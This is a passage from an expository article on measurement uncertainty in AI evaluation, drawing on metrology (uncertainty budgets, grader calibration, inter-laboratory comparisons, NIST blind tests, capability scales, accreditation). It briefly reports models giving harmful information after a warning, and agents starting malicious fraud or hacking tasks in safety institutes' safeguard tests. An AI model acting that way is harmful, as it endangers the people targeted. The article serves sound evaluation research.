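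The formula also assumes that the measurement model is roughly linear over the range of the uncertainties. For models that aren't, a companion guide offers a Monte Carlo method, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Data science for the SI*. In this method, a computer draws random values for the inputs many times and records how much the result varies.

### Questions and attempts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite population of similar questions, which is a good starting point. For example, if a model gets 80% of 200 questions right and each answer scores 1 or 0, the scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With one attempt per question, the standard uncertainty of the model's overall score is √(0.16/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

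Repeated attempts reduce this figure, but only up to a point. Suppose that 0.10 of the variance lies between questions, because some are harder for the model than others, and 0.06 lies within questions, because the model does not always give the same answer to the same question. With ten attempts per question, the standard uncertainty depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

- For accuracy on these 200 questions, it is √(0.06/2,000), or 0.5 points.
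- For accuracy on the wider population of such questions, it is √(0.10/200 + 0.06/2,000), or 2.3 points.

A hundred attempts per question would reduce the first figure to 0.2 points but leave the second almost unchanged, at 2.2. Only adding more questions can reduce the second figure substantially.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first measurand *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*, and asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating. A developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of tasks needs benchmark accuracy. A buyer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because the buyer's questions will not be the 200 in the test. The 2.3 points are also less reliable than the 0.5, because people who build real benchmarks do not draw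 their questions at random from any population.

Questions are often related, which breaks the assumption of independence. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 grade-school math problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this with data from Anthropic's models, the standard uncertainty on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. When two models answer the same questions, correlation between their scores can reduce the uncertainty of the difference between them. If each model has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points on 200 questions, and their scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the difference has a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 without the correlation.

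Some evaluators try to remove the variance within questions by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under test and may only move the variance elsewhere. For example, on a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a temperature of zero makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts no longer reduce the uncertainty.

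NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form,

log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. The evaluator assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution and estimates everything at once. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, describes what this showed for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (assorted reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). When the assumptions fit the data, the mixed models gave about the same generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not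 in generalized accuracy, so a ranking that was sound for those questions might not hold for others like them.

The mixed models also showed that chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for the 22 AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and a task about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their scores differed more from question to question. On the fallacy task, they were less consistent on each question and their scores differed less between questions, so repeated attempts would reduce the uncertainty more there.

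Agent tests often have too few tasks for any of these formulas, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian method for tests with fewer than 20 data points. It uses results from related tasks when estimating the score on each one, but evaluators must specify in advance which values are plausible.

### Calibrating the grader

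The calculation so far takes for granted that someone knows which answers are right. Often another AI model decides, and its mistakes don't cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

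Here *p* is the share of answers that the grader passes, and *θ* is the share that are correct. The sensitivity *q*₁ is the probability that the grader passes a correct answer, and the specificity *q*₀ is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. The evaluator estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ by having people label a sample of answers that the grader has also marked.

Suppose that the grader in the invented benchmark passed 78% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected score is

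(0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80

so the 80% was a corrected result all along. This grader underrates good models and overrates weak ones. It would give a model with a true accuracy of 30% a score of 35.5%, and would shrink every gap between two models by 15%.

The human labels limit how accurate the correction can be. When people have labeled 210 correct and 210 incorrect answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the correction a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. Running the grader on more unlabeled answers does not reduce this uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows that with only 48 labeled examples for each of two test conditions, the corrected difference between the conditions could lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

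The example leaves out the random error that a real grader's mistakes add to the 2.3 points from sampling. If those mistakes were independent from one attempt to the next, the uncertainty would rise only to 2.4 points. It would rise further if the grader made the same mistake on all ten attempts at a question, which seems likely. The human labels are also imperfect, although Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth.

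Calibrating the grader on one model's answers and applying the correction to another's is more dangerous. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. For one grader on the biology questions, the denominator of the correction formula was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. On the biology questions, a shared correction reversed which model appeared better, with apparently high confidence. Evaluators who compare models should therefore label some answers from each of them.

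An AI grader's scores still need correction when the grader agrees closely with people. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on uncorrected AI grades produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric grades, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

### The full budget

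Prompt wording also affects the score. Suppose earlier tests suggest that rewording the prompt moves this model's score by at most 3.5 points either way. A Type B evaluation gives a standard uncertainty of 3.5/√3 = 2.0 points. The measurement model is now *y* = raw pass rate + grader correction + wording correction, and the evaluator can fill in what metrologists call an uncertainty budget.

| Input | Estimate | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty |
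|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, 200 questions, ten attempts each | 78% | Type A | 2.3 points |
| Correction for the grader | +2 points | Type A, from 420 human labels | 1.5 points |
| Correction for prompt wording | 0 | Type B | 2.0 points |
| **Result** | **80%** | √(2.3² + 1.5² + 2.0²) | **3.4 points** |

With a coverage factor of 2, the expanded uncertainty is 6.8 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the value lies between 73% and 87%. The usual error bar, which covers only sampling error, would have run from 75% to 85%.

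The budget also shows where to spend money. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the combined figure to 3.0 points, but even an infinite number would leave 2.5. Averaging over several wordings would shrink the wording term. If the ten attempts had already used different wordings, part of the effect would appear in the scatter of the scores, and adding the full 2.0 points would count that part twice. Specifying one exact prompt in the definition of the measurand would remove the wording term, but the result would apply only to that prompt. The 3.4 points exclude differences between laboratories and definitional uncertainty, such as that from METR's choice of how to count cheating.

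*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the size of such hidden terms by varying several settings at once. For a safety benchmark, three AI judges each classified 141 model responses as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The experiment took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

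About 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. The wording of the instructions and the temperature contributed less than 5% each. The usual standard error was 43% too small, and the usual 95% intervals contained the right value 80% of the time. When the judges rated political ideology on a five-point scale, that fell to 49%. Messing's fuller calculation raised both figures to 93%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, the usual standard error was 57% too small, but the intervals still contained the right value 93% of the time for single models, because wording happened to matter little for two of the three. The intervals were still too narrow for ranking models with similar scores.

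Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stays the same. Reducing that error need not be expensive. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single run. The full design would have cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

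These percentages will not carry over to other tests, and they depend on the scale used. On a log-odds scale, the judges' share of the variance in the same safety data rises from 44% to 87%. The share for wording is probably too low, because an AI model wrote the alternative instructions and they may resemble each other more than instructions from different researchers would. Averaging over several judges does not remove a bias they all share, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal.

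A developer can exploit any variation that evaluators leave unmeasured. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale without improving the model.

### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, comparing a grader with human labels is a form of calibration. AI researchers usually use the word to mean probabilistic calibration, which is often measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that level of confidence. A model that claims 80% confidence in each of 2,000 answers and gets 1,600 right has an error of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero error even when its stated confidence does not help separate right answers from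 wrong ones.

An accurate model does not necessarily have good probabilistic calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated. It asked each model to state its confidence and scored it by the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

A grader is itself a model, so it can have either kind of calibration without the other. The grader in the invented benchmark grades 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 94% of the answers correctly. If it reports 99% confidence in every verdict, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points, but the evaluator can still correct the pass rate because people have measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

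Suppose a second grader reports 94% confidence in every verdict and is right 94% of the time. Its probabilistic calibration is perfect, but nobody has measured its sensitivity and specificity. They could be 0.95 and 0.90, in which case it would pass 78% of the answers, or 0.925 and 1.00, in which case it would pass 74%. Its confidence figures fit both cases equally well, so the evaluator cannot use them to choose a correction.

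### When the output is a category

The GUM applies to the invented benchmark because a score is a quantity, even though each answer is graded only "right" or "wrong". A diagnosis, or the type of land in a satellite image, is a nominal property, which means its values are categories. There is no distance between categories such as "forest" and "water", so their standard deviation can't be calculated. The VIM uses "measurement" only for quantities and "examination" for nominal properties, and the GUM has no general method for the uncertainty of an examination.

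Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose to fill this gap. The classifier assigns a probability to every category, and the evaluator summarizes how spread out the probabilities are in a number between 0 (certainty) and 1 (all categories equally likely). One candidate is the normalized entropy,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

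for *k* categories. If a classifier gives forest 70%, water 15% and city 15%, *H* is 0.75. If it gives forest 70%, water 30% and city nothing, *H* is 0.56, because the classifier has ruled out one possibility. A simpler candidate, Wilcox's variation ratio, uses only the probability of the top category and gives 0.45 in both cases. Metrologists have not agreed on which summary to use, so anyone who reports one has to name it.

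Bilson and colleagues, most of whom work at NPL, test the framework on classifying land cover and on detecting irregular heartbeats with wearable sensors. They also show how to pass the full set of probabilities to a later calculation, which preserves the uncertainty when one system's output becomes another's input. The calculated uncertainties still depend on how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. If a classifier assigns a 99% probability to forest whenever it detects trees, but is right only 80% of the time, the calculated uncertainty will be close to zero.

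## Comparing results between laboratories and over time

### Repeatability and reproducibility

An uncertainty budget is a laboratory's own estimate of how far off its result may be. Another laboratory can check that estimate by measuring the same thing. Metrologists call the agreement between results *repeatability* when the same people repeat a measurement with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, within a short time. They call it *reproducibility* when the place, the people and the equipment change. AI researchers often call a result reproducible if someone can rerun the original code and get the same number, which is closer to the metrologist's repeatability.

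The two are related by

*s*²(reproducibility) = *s*²(repeatability) + *s*²(between laboratories)

where each *s* is a standard deviation. An evaluator who runs a test a hundred times learns a great deal about the first term on the right and nothing about the second.

To estimate the second term, laboratories measure the same item, such as a weight that they send from one to the next, and compare results. They judge each pair by the normalized difference,

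*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results and *U*₁ and *U*₂ their expanded uncertainties. By convention, a value of 1 or less counts as agreement. Suppose that two laboratories test the same AI model and report scores of 78 ± 6 and 70 ± 5. Then *E* is 8 / √(36 + 25) = 1.02, just outside agreement. Two laboratories with correct uncertainties would differ by this much about once in 25 comparisons, so the result is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that either of them made a mistake.

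A laboratory can also get agreement just by claiming a larger uncertainty. If the first laboratory had reported 78 ± 12, *E* would have been 0.62. Organizers of such comparisons therefore need to check that the stated uncertainties are small enough to be useful.

### What happened when AI institutes compared results

AI laboratories can all download the same open-weight model, so they don't have to ship anything to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of math problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the text.

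| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. Fixing these differences reduced the standard deviation of their scores from 3.4 points to 0.9.

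The institutes did not define their ± figures, but those for GSM8K match one standard uncertainty from sampling only 1,319 questions. Because the institutes all used the same questions, that uncertainty cannot explain a difference between their results. The British and American results still differ by 1.6 points, or about 21 questions, so some difference in method probably remains.

On SQuAD2.0, the British and American scores are 9.4 points apart. If the ± figures are standard uncertainties, doubling them gives *E* = 9.4 / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 9.4, which is far from agreement. The Americans had measured a different quantity, because they had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake here, so debugging will not make the scores agree.

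NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, and to record each prompt change and its effect.

The network's next exercise tested graders more than laboratories. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language with the same AI grader, and institutes then graded the responses by hand in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese. The AI grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement,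 the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning.

The Japanese results show how this distorts a comparison. On one set of 400 prompts, people judged 81 of one model's responses and 30 of the other's unacceptable. The AI grader rejected 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, and it never rejected a response that people had accepted. The models' rates of acceptable responses were therefore 80% and 92.5% by human judgment, a gap of nearly 13 points, but 90% and 97% by the AI grader's, a gap of 7.5 points.

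People also graded differently, even with a shared grading guide. When a model accidentally repeated a password, the Chinese grader counted it as a leak and the English grader did not. Canada's team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violation no longer tested for it.

Disagreement was higher when the network tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a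 question. People failed these agents because they had started the task, but some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished it. Part of the increase may come from better procedure. In the earlier exercise, the Japanese annotators could see the AI grader's verdicts, whereas this time the organizers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

Seah and colleagues also report on hacking tasks that British, European and Australian teams gave to two open-weight models. The teams agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two models and 119 tasks, and more capable models may make better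 use of a larger limit.

UK AISI reports that the agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Laboratories that use the same faulty setup may all get scores that are too low, so their results could agree closely and still be wrong.

### NIST's blind tests

Long before these exercises, NIST had a simpler way to avoid differences between laboratories, which was to run the test itself. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, NIST gives every team the same documents and search requests, and human assessors judge which of the documents found are relevant. In its speech evaluations, which date from the 1980s, NIST has scored different teams' transcripts of the same recordings by their word error rate:

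WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system got wrong, *D* is the number it left out, *I* is the number it wrongly added, and *N* is the number of words spoken. For face recognition, developers give their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have not seen.

NIST's tests of face recognition software let people follow progress across a whole industry. In 2018, NIST reported that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with 4% in 2014. A developer's own claim of a twentyfold improvement would have been much less convincing, since the developer could have chosen the photographs.

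Ellen Voorhees, a NIST researcher, had additional assessors judge documents that had already been judged for TREC. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors called relevant, typically fewer than half were called relevant by both. The search systems' scores changed with the assessor, but their ranking hardly changed. A common test can therefore compare systems reliably even when their scores depend on who did the grading.

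NIST has since applied the approach to generative AI. In its GenAI challenge, launched in 2024, some teams submit AI-generated content and others try to distinguish it from human work. A detector's score depends on how good the competing generators are, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a broader program that started in July 2026. Organizations contribute private datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. Keeping the data private prevents developers from training on it. NIST plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with every score, which many leaderboards omit. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but it launched with three and had results from only one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the three tasks, which involve analyzing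 images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

A blind test makes results comparable because all participants share the same data, scoring rule and laboratory, but the results are not traceable because the score has no documented link to a reference outside the test. Nobody can convert a failure rate of 0.2% on one collection of photographs into a rate for another collection. NIST's *FAQs* on the new program warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Almost thirty years after the first TREC, NIST still listed a method for comparing search systems across different test collections as a research project. Using a single laboratory also hides that laboratory's errors, since there is no second result to compare with the first.

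### Putting different tests on one scale

A common scale would let evaluators compare models that took different tests. The research organization Epoch AI has built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting results from many benchmarks to the equation

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *p* is the model's expected score, which one can read as its chance of success. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. If enough models have scores on several of the benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

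The data cannot determine where zero falls on this scale. If Epoch added 100 to every *C* and every *D*, the differences and the predicted scores would stay the same. The data cannot determine the size of a point either, because doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *a* leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch sets both by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

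On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the distance between the two anchors. This does not make it "16% more capable" than GPT-5, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius.

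The Celsius scale also began with two anchors, the freezing and boiling points of water, set at 0 and 100 degrees. Anyone with pure water and a barometer can recreate those anchors and check a thermometer against them. But Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a new laboratory cannot run it and has to rely on old results. An open-weight model such as Llama-3.1 405B would be a better anchor because laboratories can keep exact copies, though they would also have to agree on the software around it, as the GSM8K comparison showed.

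Epoch's values can also shift when it adds new results and refits the equation. Temperature scales have changed too. The International Temperature Scale of 1990 moved the boiling point of water from 100 °C to 99.974 °C, but metrologists published the conversion from the old scale, so earlier measurements remained comparable with later ones.

The British and American institutes use a similar scale for hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 100 points higher has a 64% chance. This unit is easier to interpret than Epoch's, though it still depends on which tasks are in the pool. The institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a wider interval than the other models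 because they had tested it on only one of the benchmarks used for the scale, with 41 tasks.

Any scale with one number per model assumes that a single ability explains most of the results. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. It found a strong general factor whose relationship to model size was much more stable than that of the ordinary scores (reliability of 0.97 versus 0.53, out of 1), which supports using a common scale. But adding a separate factor for each benchmark improved predictions of held-out answers, and progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another. So although a single number fairly summarizes how advanced a model is overall, it is a poor basis for choosing between two models for a particular job.

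METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are traceable to the SI second, but the horizon itself is not traceable because it also depends on the people METR timed and the tasks they did. METR's equation contains the human time *t* and the horizon *h* only as the ratio *t*/*h*. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would have doubled, even with the same models and accurate timing. To make the horizon traceable, METR would need a reference for the people and the tasks as well as for the time. It would also need an agreed rule for what counts as success, since GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours under one rule and more than 270 under another.

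Defenders of these scales can reply that thermometry also began without a theory. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points because their makers had marked them there, but they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. Nobody had a good enough theory of heat to determine which was right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without one by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, so he preferred them.

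The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI evaluators need a theory of intelligence before they can measure anything. Evaluators could also copy Regnault's test by building a capability scale twice, from two separate sets of benchmarks, and checking whether each model gets the same value within its uncertainty. However, Regnault could return to the boiling point of water year after year, whereas AI benchmarks leak into training data and become too easy, and companies withdraw the models that serve as anchors. The history of temperature is a reason to keep working on common scales, but it doesn't make today's AI scales traceable.

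### Accreditation

In other fields, customers usually rely on accreditation instead of checking a laboratory's methods themselves. An independent body assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The table compares the standard's main technical requirements with what AI evaluators can do now.

| Requirement | Can an AI evaluator meet it now? |
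|---|---|
| Impartiality | Yes, though an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or money has to manage the conflict of interest |
| Competent staff and records good enough to repeat the test | Yes, if it saves the model version, prompts, settings, code and transcripts; a developer may still change or withdraw a hosted model |
| Methods validated for their intended use | For narrow claims, such as accuracy on a particular kind of math problem; rarely for broad ones, such as "reasoning" |
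| An evaluation of measurement uncertainty | Yes, for the sources that it can identify |
| Traceability to the SI or another suitable reference | Not yet for capability scores, for which no generally accepted reference exists |
| Checks against other laboratories, where these are available and appropriate | Occasionally; the network's joint tests could serve as a model for a regular program |

AI evaluation may be able to meet the requirement for traceability. When a laboratory cannot trace a result to the SI, ISO/IEC 17025 lets it use another reference, such as a clearly described method accepted as fit for purpose, if suitable comparisons support it. Rockwell hardness similarly depends on a specified procedure. An AI equivalent could be a fixed set of questions, prompt and grader, together with an open-weight model whose score several laboratories had agreed on. A new laboratory would first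 test that model and compare its result with the agreed score, which would have immediately shown that Singapore's original 89.9% on GSM8K was unusual.

Accreditation covers only the tests listed in a laboratory's scope. NIST's accreditation program, NVLAP, has covered laboratories that test biometric systems, so accreditation for testing AI-based products is not new. It is unclear whether any accreditation body offered a scope specifically for language model testing in 2026. A buyer who hears that an AI evaluator is accredited should therefore ask for the scope and check that it lists the exact test, because accreditation for general software testing would not cover it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute, since that standard covers how an organization manages its AI systems, not whether its test results are right.
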